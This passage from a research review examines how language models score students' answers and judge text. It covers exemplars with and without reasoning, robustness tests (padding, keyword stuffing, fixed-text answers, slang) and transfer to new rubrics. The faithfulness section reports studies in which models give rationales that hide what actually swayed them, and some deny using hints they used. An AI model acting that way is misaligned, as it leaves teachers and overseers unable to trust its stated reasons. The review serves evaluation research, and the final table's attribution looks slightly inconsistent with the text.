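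The rater has a keyword effect of 0 and a link effect of 2, while a model that scores only on whether the terms appear has a keyword effect of 2 and a link effect of 0. A model that gave 2 to the longest answer and 0 to the rest would have a keyword effect of −1 and a link effect of 1, so it could no longer be mistaken for the rater.

A researcher would test exemplars by scoring many such sets under two prompts that differ only in whether the exemplars include reasoning. If including reasoning raised the link effect and lowered the keyword effect, it would have changed what the model bases its scores on. This could happen even if agreement with human raters on ordinary answers stayed the same.

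Real scoring models make the kind of error this test is meant to catch. In *Fine-tuning ChatGPT for Automatic Scoring of Written Scientific Explanations in Chinese*, Yang, Latif and colleagues (2025) used 7,626 explanations from pupils in Beijing to fine-tune and test ChatGPT. The model tended to overrate weak answers written in complex sentences and to underrate strong ones that summarised or gave a simple causal explanation. It made these errors even though fine-tuning had given it far more scored answers than the handful in a typical scoring prompt.

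### The same content in another style

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote model answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three versions of each answer, changing only the style: one with grammar and spelling errors, one in slang, and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open-weight models scored all the answers from 1 to 10 and were told not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or informal language. The table shows how many points the essays lost on average.

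| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant penalty, Qwen's deduction of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. A model can check that x = 4 however the pupil words it, but separating an essay's argument from its wording is harder. It is also harder for the researchers, who wrote the altered versions themselves and had human scores for each question, not for each version. A human rater might also have given a lower score to an essay whose argument had become vaguer in slang.

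Real essays show a similar pattern, though the cause is harder to isolate. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), an open-weight model scored TOEFL essays that official raters had placed in the same band. It gave higher scores to native speakers of German, French, Italian or Spanish than to native speakers of Japanese, Korean or Chinese. Its agreement with the official band differed by about 18 percentage points between the two groups. However, there are only three bands, so essays in the same band may differ in quality as well as style.

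A system built on newer models was much steadier. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested it on 545 short responses to questions about handling situations such as a conflict in a group project. GPT-5 models check each response for features such as collaboration, and a statistical formula fitted to human ratings converts the features into a score from 1 to 5. Writing quality is not supposed to affect the score.

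| Change to the response | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole response repeated | 2.82 |
| Added sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Added summary of the situation, making the response 77% longer | 3.12 |
| Added stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| 30% chance of an error at each character | 2.98 |
| Simpler wording, from a tenth-grade to a fourth-grade reading level | 3.00 |
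| Response paired with another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Response paired with a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Naming the skill, a mild form of keyword stuffing, did not raise scores. The stock sentence raised the average score slightly and reduced the standard deviation from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak responses gained more than the average shows. Responses to the wrong question scored much lower, but when that question tested the same skill as the right one, only 13% of them got the minimum score. The system apparently gives some credit for sounding collaborative in general.

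Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only this system. Its formula came from more than 26,000 human-rated responses, so its robustness is weak evidence that a model given five exemplars in a prompt would also be robust.

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) replaced pupils' science answers with fixed text, such as the single word "solution", and had Qwen 2.5 72B grade them using a prompt with a rubric and a reference answer. The model rejected more than 90% of these and similar attacks. In some of the remaining cases, it took a justification from the reference answer and credited the pupil with it. It was more easily misled by real answers, and often gave partial credit to those that raters had called irrelevant.

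Deng and colleagues also made small changes to real answers. Paraphrasing didn't reduce agreement with the raters, but replacing words with synonyms reduced it more than any other change, including typing errors. The model may depend on keywords, but a program chose the synonyms, and some of them changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the model was right to change its score in those cases. Models that judge other models' output can also be sensitive to spelling. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), small character-level changes to long answers made GPT-4o 9–10% worse at predicting which answer people preferred.

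### Length

Length is the classic surface cue, and scorers trained on human scores can depend on it heavily. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, found that duplicating an essay's text could raise the score a fine-tuned scorer gave it. Walsh and Ivan report that the average gain was 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6, and their own system took points off for duplicated text.

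Prompted models tend to use length less than raters do. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) had 18 models score 1,000 essays zero-shot. The human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with essay length, while the median for the models was 0.42. Kucia and colleagues likewise attribute the bias in their models' scores mainly to strictness rather than overreliance on length. Using length less is a handicap for small models. In *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026), a formula using only essay length reached a QWK of 0.523, higher than any model tested.

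Exemplars could improve agreement with human raters just by teaching a model that longer essays score higher. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* reports that length still correlated at 0.64 with the human scores after adjusting for the median model score, so a model could gain a lot of agreement this way. Raters may be rewarding the ideas and detail that longer essays contain, in which case a model that learned to count words would have learned the wrong rule. Including a long, repetitive exemplar with a low score would make that rule harder to learn, and testing the model on padded essays would show whether it had learned the rule anyway.

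### Altered essays with and without exemplars

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, come closest to using altered essays to test exemplars. They corrected errors, introduced new ones, made the language simpler or more complex, and shuffled the sentences, then compared the scores before and after.

Agreement with raters was a poor guide to which features of an essay affected a model's scores. On TOEFL essays, BERT, a small model fine-tuned on nearly 10,000 scored essays, reached a QWK of 0.736, while GPT-4 without exemplars reached only 0.380. But shuffling sentences across the whole essay lowered BERT's scores by an average of just 0.01 on a 1-to-5 scale, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4. TOEFL raters are supposed to reward organisation, yet it barely affected the scores of the model that agreed with them better.

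Scored exemplars raised GPT-4's QWK from 0.261 to 0.466 on essays by English learners at school. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 remained sensitive to the alterations, and suggest that the exemplars mainly corrected its harshness. This is evidence that graded examples don't always push a model towards shortcuts. It may matter that GPT-4 was much stronger than Mixtral, or that it was scoring essays rather than writing a rubric. These exemplars also seem to have given scores without reasoning.

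None of these perturbation studies tested a prompt with CoT exemplars, so there is no direct evidence on whether a rater's reasoning makes a model less dependent on surface cues. Some indirect evidence comes from GUIDE, a method by Chu and colleagues. Its exemplars pair similar answers that received different scores and explain why the scores differ. On teachers' answers about how to teach mathematics, GUIDE gave the correct score 71% of the time, compared with 59% for a fixed set of exemplars and 66% for BRIDGE, which chooses exemplars for overall accuracy. GUIDE and BRIDGE both chose from exemplars that all had rationales, so the difference in their accuracy does not show how much the rationales helped.

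Chu and colleagues also report that GUIDE makes far fewer errors between neighbouring scores than BRIDGE on a physics dataset, 8% against 19%. That dataset has only two scores, so every error is between neighbouring scores, and BRIDGE's reported accuracy of 90% implies an error rate of 10%, not 19%. GUIDE's advantage on this dataset is therefore probably about two percentage points.

GUIDE did not alter any answers, but its method of finding pairs of similar answers with different human scores could supply a test. A researcher could set aside some of these pairs and count a pair as correct only if the model scored both answers correctly. A model that relied on the words the two answers share would fail most of them.

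## Experiments that alter or remove the reasoning

If a CoT exemplar is useful because of the rater's reasoning, corrupting that reasoning should make the exemplar less useful. Researchers have tested this on arithmetic, general knowledge and other tasks with definite answers. They have also tested whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes for itself. This is a separate question, because a model could learn a lot from a rater's reasoning and still write rationales that have little to do with its scores.

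### Wrong labels and wrong steps

An early experiment, in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), used exemplars that had labels but no reasoning, and replaced the labels with random ones. It tested six language models on tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, usually with 16 exemplars. For nearly all the models, performance fell by no more than 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. Even exemplars whose labels were all wrong led to better performance than no exemplars, although they lowered GPT-J's classification performance by nearly 10 points compared with correct labels.

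Other changes lowered performance more. It usually fell by 3 to 16 points when Min and colleagues replaced the exemplars' texts with random sentences from elsewhere. It fell by 5 to 16 points when they used random English words as labels, in the setups where the model had to produce the label itself. The exemplars apparently helped by showing what texts to expect and which labels to choose from. The models could already distinguish praise from complaint, so the exemplars only had to identify that as the task.

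However, which label goes with which text sometimes does affect a model's output. Tang and colleagues planted a sentence in film reviews, and it misled OPT-13B because it appeared with one label in the exemplars.

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared exemplars with and without explanations on three tasks. In the first, a synthetic task, the model read statements about who spends time with whom and what each person does, then answered a question such as "Who hangs out with a student?" The explanation cited the two statements that gave the answer. In the second, the model answered questions that needed facts from two paragraphs, with misleading paragraphs mixed in. In the third, it decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two OpenAI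 models of the time.

| Model and exemplars | Synthetic | Two paragraphs | Two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, answers only | 54.8 | 53.2 | 56.8 |
| InstructGPT, explanation before answer | 58.5 | 58.2 | 41.8 |
| InstructGPT, explanation after answer | 53.6 | 51.5 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002, answers only | 72.0 | 77.7 | 69.1 |
| text-davinci-002, explanation before answer | 86.9 | 82.4 | 75.6 |
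| text-davinci-002, explanation after answer | 81.1 | 77.2 | 69.4 |

Only text-davinci-002 gained on every task when the explanation came before the answer. InstructGPT lost 15 points on one task, and the two other models tested, GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, gained little or did worse. Ye and Durrett contrast these results with the large gains in arithmetic and suggest that reasoning about a given text is different. Scoring a pupil's answer also involves reasoning about a given text, so these results may apply to it.

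In the last row, the explanation comes after the answer, so the model answers before writing any reasoning. Text-davinci-002 still gained 9 points on the synthetic task, so the explanations in the exemplars must have conveyed something by themselves, perhaps which statements to look for. They gave no measurable benefit on the other two tasks.

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) kept the correct answers in the exemplars but made the reasoning invalid. In one exemplar, two sisters have 32 and 42 chocolates and eat 35. The valid reasoning adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. In other versions, they shuffled the steps of the valid reasoning or replaced them with reasoning about something else. They tested text-davinci-002 on 800 school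 maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and on 125 general-knowledge questions that each need two facts. They scored the knowledge questions with F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers.

| Reasoning in the exemplars | Maths, % correct | Knowledge, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Valid steps, shuffled | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| About something else | 11.0 | 23.9 |
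| None | 15.4 | 20.6 |

Wang, Min and colleagues report that exemplars with invalid reasoning preserve 80 to 90% of the performance achieved with valid reasoning. This measure is generous, because the model solved 15.4% of the maths problems with no reasoning in the exemplars. Valid reasoning added 33.1 points, and invalid reasoning still added 24.1, or 73% as much. Shuffling valid steps did much more harm than replacing them with invalid ones in a sensible order. In maths, reasoning about an unrelated problem was worse than no reasoning.

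The model did not copy the invalid logic. When it got a problem right after seeing the invalid exemplars, its own steps were almost always sound. It had learned arithmetic in training, and the exemplars seem to have prompted it to write out its steps without teaching it which steps to take.

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) divided exemplars into the symbols a model reasons about, such as numbers or names, the patterns that connect them, such as equations, and the surrounding text, then changed one component at a time. The table shows what happened to the success rate of PaLM-62B, a Google model, when they replaced the symbols with placeholders such as Greek letters or with unusual values such as decimals, invented athletes and dates after the year 3000.

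| Task | No reasoning | Ordinary reasoning | Placeholders | Unusual values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 10.1% | 27.4% | 25.7% | 28.2% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 71.1% | 93.7% | 92.1% | 79.7% |
| Date calculations | 31.6% | 45.2% | 37.4% | 44.5% |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0% | 60.6% | 61.8% | 80.0% |

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh report that the actual numbers in the exemplars hardly mattered for maths and sorting, though sorting improved when the numbers were larger. Whether the patterns were true also made almost no difference, but removing either the patterns or the text eliminated the benefit of the reasoning. They conclude that the steps mainly show a model what to reproduce in its output, not how to solve the task.

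That conclusion fits two of the tasks better than the others. The date exemplars kept less than half of their gain with placeholders. The sports exemplars lost most of theirs when they included claims such as that juggling paper cups is part of basketball. Content seems to matter more in exemplars that contain claims about the world than in those that show how to do a sum.

These experiments suggest that a worked example conveys a format, some relevant vocabulary and an order of steps, and that the validity of the steps matters less. If this holds for scoring, a CoT exemplar would influence the model's output mostly through its template of evidence, criterion and score, and little through the rater's judgement in applying the criterion. That would explain why GPT-4's outputs in Lee and colleagues' study followed the structure of the CoT exemplars while its average accuracy did not improve.

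### Noise in the exemplars of stronger models

The models in those experiments date from 2022 or earlier. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, ran similar tests on newer open-weight models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They used GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, so the zero-shot prompt also produced reasoning.

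Researchers corrupted the exemplars by replacing half of the text with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word with "XXX". Accuracy barely fell in most settings. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, sometimes did slightly better with the half-erased exemplars than with intact ones.

For these models, zero-shot prompting matched or outperformed even intact exemplars in most comparisons, although Cheng and colleagues tried several established methods of choosing the exemplars. The largest Qwen2.5 model, however, did better on MATH with six solutions written by a stronger model than with none, and weaker or older models such as Llama 2 7B still gained a good deal from exemplars. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models no longer need worked reasoning in a prompt because their training included so much of it.

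Part of the earlier advantage of exemplars came from how the models' answers were marked. A common evaluation program took the last number in the output as the answer. Without exemplars, models often put the answer in a marked box and then wrote something else, so the program counted correct answers as wrong. Exemplars led the models to finish with the answer. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the program, zero-shot prompting did better than prompting with exemplars. The same error could affect a study of scoring. If a program takes the last number, it will record "This answer earns 1 point out of 2" as a score of 2, and exemplars that end in "Score: 1" will seem to improve the model's judgement.

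Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore exemplars. They found that the models' attention, a measure of how strongly each new word draws on earlier ones, was low for that part of the prompt. But one of their results suggests that "ignore" is too strong. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 problems wrong without exemplars and 182 wrong with eight of them, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. The exemplars changed which problems it got wrong, though perhaps no more systematically than any other change to the prompt would have. Similarly, two scoring prompts that agree equally well with human raters could give wrong scores to different pupils.

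### Conventions that a model cannot work out

Arithmetic is a poor guide to scoring in one respect. The sum of 32 and 42 is always 74, so a model can disregard an exemplar that gets it wrong. But whether "steam" counts as water vapour in the question about the iced glass depends on what the raters decided, which the model can't learn from its training and may not find in the rubric. Min and colleagues' results also suggest that this difference matters, since their exemplars mattered most for things the models could not have guessed, such as which labels to use.

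Some of the scoring results differ from the mathematics results. Xiong and colleagues used a newer model than those Cheng and colleagues tested. Adding five analysed stories to the evidence-centred prompt still improved its agreement with the raters in every grade, so this strong model did not ignore the exemplars. But in Cohn and colleagues' later study, GPT-4o gained little from two CoT exemplars on two tasks and did worse with them on the third.

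Neither study corrupted the reasoning, so the gains could have come from the pupils' texts and the form of the analysis instead of from what the analysis said. A test would need a convention that the model could not guess. Suppose the raters accept "steam" because they accept any everyday word for water in the air. Every prompt includes the answer "Steam in the room cooled on the glass and turned to water", scored 2, and only the reasoning varies:

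| Reasoning in the exemplar | Score that follows for "Mist in the air cooled on the glass and turned to water" |
|---|---|
| "Steam" earns the first point because any everyday word for water in the air will do | 2 |
| "Steam" earns the first point because it is a scientific term, and the rubric requires one | 1 |
| None | Either |

The two rationales have the same form and both justify the exemplar's score, but only the first accurately reflects the raters' decision. If the model scores answers with "mist", "moisture" and "damp" differently under the two prompts, it is using the rationale's content. If the scores don't change, the rationale supplies little more than a format, as in arithmetic.

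The reasoning in Lee and colleagues' exemplar about the mirror departed from the rubric. Comparing it with a corrected version could have served as such a test, but they did not run the corrected version.

### Whether the stated reasons determined the answer

A teacher who reads a model's rationale wants to know whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the score. Careful reading can't establish this, because an unfaithful rationale can still make sense. Researchers therefore alter or remove the reasoning and check whether the score changes.

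Researchers can change the model's reasoning and see whether the score changes. In the iced-glass exercise, they could stop the model just before it gives a score, replace "does not mention cooling" in its rationale with "mentions cooling", and let it continue. If the score depends on the rationale, it should rise by a point. If the score stays the same, the model is basing it on something else, most likely the pupil's answer directly.

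Researchers can also add something to the prompt that should not affect the score, such as a note saying that a colleague gave the answer a 2. Suppose a model gives a 2 to 30 of 100 answers without the note, and to those 30 plus 20 more with it. If 3 of the rationales for those 20 mention the colleague, the model has acknowledged the influence in 15% of the changed scores. The other 80 answers are excluded because the note did not visibly affect their scores. Researchers should also run the original prompt twice, since some scores may change by chance.

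In the best-known experiment of this type, Turpin, Michael and colleagues arranged multiple-choice exemplars so that the right answer was always option A (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023). This swayed the models towards A on new questions, and they justified their choices without mentioning the pattern. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls the work foundational because it showed that features of a prompt can systematically shift a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning.

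In that experiment the bias came from the exemplars, although the reasoning in each of them may have been sound. A scoring prompt can have the same fault. If three of its four exemplars score 2, the model may favour a 2 and then cite a phrase from the pupil's answer to support it. Some of Dinh and colleagues' judges were already prone to repeating an example's grade. A teacher would see a quotation and a criterion and have no reason to suspect the exemplars. Rescoring the same answers with the exemplars in a different order and with a different balance of scores would expose the problem.

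According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, later experiments found the same effect in newer, dedicated reasoning models. Some of these models said they saw no hint in the question while demonstrably using one.

Researchers dispute how much this shows about faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A rationale might describe real steps towards a score and leave out one of several influences. If a colleague's note only settles the score of a borderline answer, a rationale that discusses the pupil's vague wording is incomplete but not invented. The omission may still matter to a teacher, because later answers will come without a note and the model may score them differently.

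Some of Ye and Durrett's exemplars put the explanation after the answer, so the model's explanation could not have determined its answer. The model was justifying a decision it had already made, as Lumley's rater did with the spelling errors. On the synthetic task, InstructGPT's explanations supported its answers 95% of the time but were factually correct only 52% of the time. Asking for the explanation first did not guarantee a good one either. InstructGPT's explanations were then factually correct 73% of the time and supported its answers only 65% of the time. For the stronger text-davinci-002, those figures were 92% and 85%.

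Even when the model wrote its explanation after its answer, the explanation was factually correct and the answer right, or both were wrong, in 90% of cases. A school could use this to check scores without knowing what determined them. If a rationale quotes words that are not in the pupil's answer, a person should probably look at that answer. This check would miss cases like those in which GPT-4 quoted the right evidence but gave a score that did not follow from it.

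### How reasoning narrows a judge's scores

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that telling a model to reason before it judges a text often makes its scores worse. Models that judge text are usually told to do this in the belief that it improves their scores.

Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, including each number on the scale. Suppose that for one answer about the glass it gives 0 a probability of 0.1, 1 a probability of 0.5 and 2 a probability of 0.4. Usually we see only the most probable score, or mode, which is 1. The mean is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.3, which reflects how close the model was to giving a 2. If another answer has probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, its mode is also 1 but its mean is 0.7, so the mean can distinguish answers that have the same mode.

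Wang, Zhang and Choi had four models score pairs of responses from other language models, one response at a time, on a scale from 1 to 9. One prompt asked for a short explanation before the score, and the other asked for the score alone. A model was right about a pair if it gave the higher score to the response that human annotators preferred, and it got half credit for a tie. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 such pairs.

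| Judge | Mode, with explanation | Mode, without | Mean, with explanation | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Removing the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when Wang, Zhang and Choi used the mean of the model's score distribution, but by only 1.4 points when they used the mode. For GPT-4o, the explanation made little difference, and it helped slightly with the mode. Explanations therefore do little harm when someone uses a strong model and reads only the score it writes. They reduce accuracy mainly for small models and for people who use the score probabilities.

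The probabilities suffer because reasoning concentrates them on fewer scores. On RewardBench, with the scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities within a single judgement averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. By the time the model gives the score, it has committed itself to one line of argument. A standard identity shows what gets lost. If S is the score and R is the reasoning that precedes it, then

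$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid R)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid R]\big)$$

The first term on the right is the spread in scores that remains once the reasoning is fixed, and the second is the spread between the scores that different pieces of reasoning lead to. If a model's reasoning supports a 1 half of the time and a 2 the other half, and the model gives the supported score with certainty each time, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25. Any single judgement would then look certain, although a second run might well give a different score. Running the prompt several times and averaging the scores would recover the second term, but Wang, Zhang and Choi did not try this.

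The lost spread contains some information about hard cases. On responses that several people had rated from 0 to 4, GPT-4o's spread without an explanation correlated with disagreement among the human ratings at 0.36 for correctness and 0.24 for helpfulness, with no correlation for complexity or verbosity. These correlations are too weak to rely on, but a project looking for hard cases could start with the answers on which the model's probabilities are most spread out.

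### Explanations and consistent verdicts

A result from Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, seems to point the other way. They had thirteen models choose the better of two responses or declare a tie, then repeat the choice with the responses in the opposite order. They measured inconsistency as the share of pairs on which a model changed its verdict.

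Feng and colleagues used 650 questions with six responses each. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the responses. In the hard version, one model wrote all six, so they were much closer in quality. The judges normally explained their choice before giving a verdict, but in one experiment the researchers told them to give only the verdict.

Without explanations, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent on the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Feng and colleagues take this to mean that explanations help weaker models, while the best models don't need them. Their figures only loosely support this. Without explanations, GPT-4o mini, one of the weaker judges, became more consistent on the hard pairs, with its inconsistency falling from 50% to 42%, and Qwen3-4B, a very small model, hardly changed. Some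 of the judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, also reason internally before they write anything, and an instruction to omit the explanation may not stop that reasoning.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Feng and colleagues measured whether a judge's verdicts were consistent with each other, while Wang, Zhang and Choi mainly measured whether they matched people's. A judge that always chose the longer response would be perfectly consistent but would often disagree with people.

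The two studies also used different formats. Wang, Zhang and Choi's main result concerns scores, whereas the judges in Feng and colleagues' experiment chose between two responses. When Wang, Zhang and Choi also had their judges choose between responses, explanations mostly helped. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Without explanations, its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6%, using the mean, and its inconsistency on Feng and colleagues' easy pairs rose from 22% to 36%. Comparing two texts takes more work than scoring one, and a small model may need to write out some of its reasoning to do it.

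Wang, Zhang and Choi also reversed the order of the responses, but found that explanations made severe reversals more common. The difference from Feng and colleagues' result may come from how the two studies measured reversals. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared probabilities, so a judge that moved from 51% in favour of one response to 49% counted as almost consistent, whereas Feng and colleagues counted only verdicts and would have recorded a full reversal. An explanation makes a judge more certain of its choice, which could make reversals rarer but larger.

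Neither study used question-specific rubrics or put scored examples in the prompt. The judges had only general criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, so they had little to apply in their reasoning. Feng and colleagues found that inconsistency fell by 16% when a judge first wrote criteria for a question and then used them for every pair. Without fixed criteria, a judge may apply different standards to different pairs, and its explanations will justify each one.

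When a model scores with exemplars, reasoning before the score gives it a chance to follow the rater's steps, but the score probabilities then no longer show how close the decision was. Putting the reasoning after the score, in both the exemplars and the output, would preserve that information. Ye and Durrett's synthetic task suggests that the exemplars could still convey something in that position, but the model would write its own rationale as a justification after choosing the score, so the rationale could not have influenced it.

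## Tests on new answers, new questions and new rubrics

Most scoring experiments so far have tested exemplars on new answers to the same question. Teachers would save far more work if the exemplars also worked for new questions, or for the same question after the rubric changed. Cohn and colleagues did not test this because they wrote new exemplars for every task.

Transfer means correctly scoring cases unlike the exemplars, and it gets harder as the cases differ in more ways. The table starts from the question about the iced glass, with exemplars that record how its raters apply the rubric.

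| What is new | Example | What the exemplars still supply | What the model needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Another pupil explains the drops | The criteria and the raters' conventions, such as whether "steam" counts as vapour | Very little |
| The question | "Why does a puddle disappear on a sunny day?" | How strict the raters are, for example about a term without an explanation | The points that earn credit for evaporation |
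| The rubric | The drops again, but now with a point for naming the process | The kinds of answer pupils write | The new criteria |
| The subject | "Why did medieval towns build walls?" | The order of evidence, criterion and score | Nearly everything |

Old exemplars can harm scoring when the rubric changes. Suppose an exemplar gives "It condensed" a 0 because the pupil did not say what condensed. If the new rubric gives that answer a point, the prompt now contains a wrong score. If the exemplar includes a written reason, the model can at least compare the criterion behind the 0 with the new rubric, which it can't do with the score alone.

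### The SemEval-2013 test sets

The organisers of SemEval, a series of competitions for language-processing programs, designed a 2013 task on students' answers to test several levels of transfer. The task used two datasets, Beetle and SciEntsBank. *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (Wei, Beckman and colleagues, 2025) says that Beetle contains undergraduates' answers about electronics and SciEntsBank contains answers by pupils in grades 3 to 6 on many science topics. The answers are typically about a dozen words long. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of each test set.

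| Test set | What differs from the training data | SciEntsBank | Beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen answers | The answers only | 540 | 439 |
| Unseen questions | The questions as well | 733 | 819 |
| Unseen domains | The topics as well | 4,562 | none |

The labels, such as "correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant", mean the same in every test set, so none of the sets tests a changed rubric. The original datasets have no rubrics. Each question comes with a reference answer, and the program judges the student's answer against it.

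Recent work with prompted models mostly ignores these divisions. *S-GRADES* reports a best F1 of 0.72, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 5,835 SciEntsBank answers and 1,258 Beetle answers. These counts match the totals of the official test sets, but the paper does not report results for each test set separately. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) uses 10,804 SciEntsBank answers, the training set and all three test sets combined.

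When a model is prompted with only a few exemplars, even the "unseen answers" division can be mostly a test on new questions. The exemplar prompts in *S-GRADES* had five scored answers, drawn at random from a dataset's training data, and SciEntsBank has 197 questions. Nearly every test answer therefore belonged to a question that no exemplar covered.

Researchers who fine-tune models still need the divisions, and Sun and colleagues report results for each one. They gave the model a description of each score level and trained it to pick the level that best fitted the answer. For these two datasets, a language model had written the descriptions. They measured performance with macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each level so that rare levels count as much as common ones. The best version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.1 out of 100 on SciEntsBank's unseen questions and 74.1 on its unseen domains.

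A new topic was hardly any harder than a new question on a familiar one. This makes sense because the model had a reference answer and a description of each level for every question. It had to compare texts, which does not depend much on whether they are about magnets or plants. All the topics are also school science, so moving to the "unseen domains" is a much smaller change than moving from science to history.

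### Training data and exemplars from other tests

The losses were much larger when Sun and colleagues trained on some datasets and tested on quite different ones. The table gives the macro-F1 of Llama 3.1 8B on three of them. For the middle column, they trained the model only on data from other tests, all in English.

| Test data | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on other tests | Prompted without training |
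|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics answers, English | 89.8 | 71.3 | 49.1 |
| Answers to new questions, German | 69.6 | 56.7 | 55.3 |
| Answers on a four-level scale, Portuguese | 69.9 | 48.2 | 36.4 |

Part of the loss came from the layout of the rubrics. A model of this type processes text in order, so its representation of the description for a score of 2 also depends on the descriptions for 0 and 1 before it. Most of the training questions had three score levels, while the Portuguese ones had four. When Sun and colleagues had four models process each description separately, macro-F1 on the Portuguese answers rose by 6.9 to 12.5 points. The models had evidently learned something about how rubrics are typically arranged that didn't help when the arrangement changed.

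*S-GRADES* includes the equivalent experiment for prompts, using five exemplars from one dataset to score another. The table shows the change in QWK.

| Exemplars from | Used to score | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Essays from another dataset | −5.3% | −96.2% | +9.4% |
| Science answers | Letters and short compositions | −13.4% | −17.0% | −9.0% |
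| Letters and short compositions | Essays | −2.8% | −95.5% | +12.5% |
| Essays | Short answers | −13.2% | −47.2% | −75.5% |

Llama's two collapses may have more to do with mismatched scales than with judgement. Both happened on a dataset that combines eight sets of essays, scored on scales from 0–3 to 0–60, while the borrowed exemplars used scales of 0–6 and 0–16. A model that kept to the exemplars' scale would give very inaccurate scores even if it ranked the essays perfectly. Gemini improved on the same essays, and *S-GRADES* suggests that the letters and compositions gave it a useful structure. All three models got worse when they scored short answers with exemplars from essays, which fits the idea that an essay's score conveys little about whether a fact is right.

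These exemplars included scores but no rater's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how adding reasoning would affect the model. A reason such as "the letter omits the date of the meeting" might help the model recognize that the example concerns a different task, or it might lead the model to look for dates in a science answer.

### New rubrics for the same essays

Two related studies changed the scoring criteria while keeping the essays the same. Both used 500 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, which human coders had scored for critical thinking. The six rubrics, two for each of three broad skills, covered the use of sources, evidence, counterarguments, facts and opinions, conclusions, and logical fallacies. Each rubric had five levels, from "Not Applicable" to "Exemplifying".

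In *When Rubrics Change*, Ashok Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the four rubrics for two of the skills and tested it on the two rubrics for the third. They repeated this, holding out each skill in turn. At test time the model had the full text of the new rubric but had never trained on scores given under it. It wrote a short justification before each score, having been trained on justifications that GPT-4.1 wrote to fit the human scores.

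Their study alone can't show how large the loss is, because it has no result for a rubric that the model had trained on. *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (Peczuh, Lehman and colleagues, 2025) reports that result for the same essays and model. The table combines the two studies. Krippendorff's alpha, like QWK, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

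| Study | Rubric in training | Test essays in training | Accuracy | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peczuh and colleagues | Yes | No | 57.3% | 0.588 |
| Peczuh and colleagues | No | Yes, under other rubrics | 45.7% | 0.422 |
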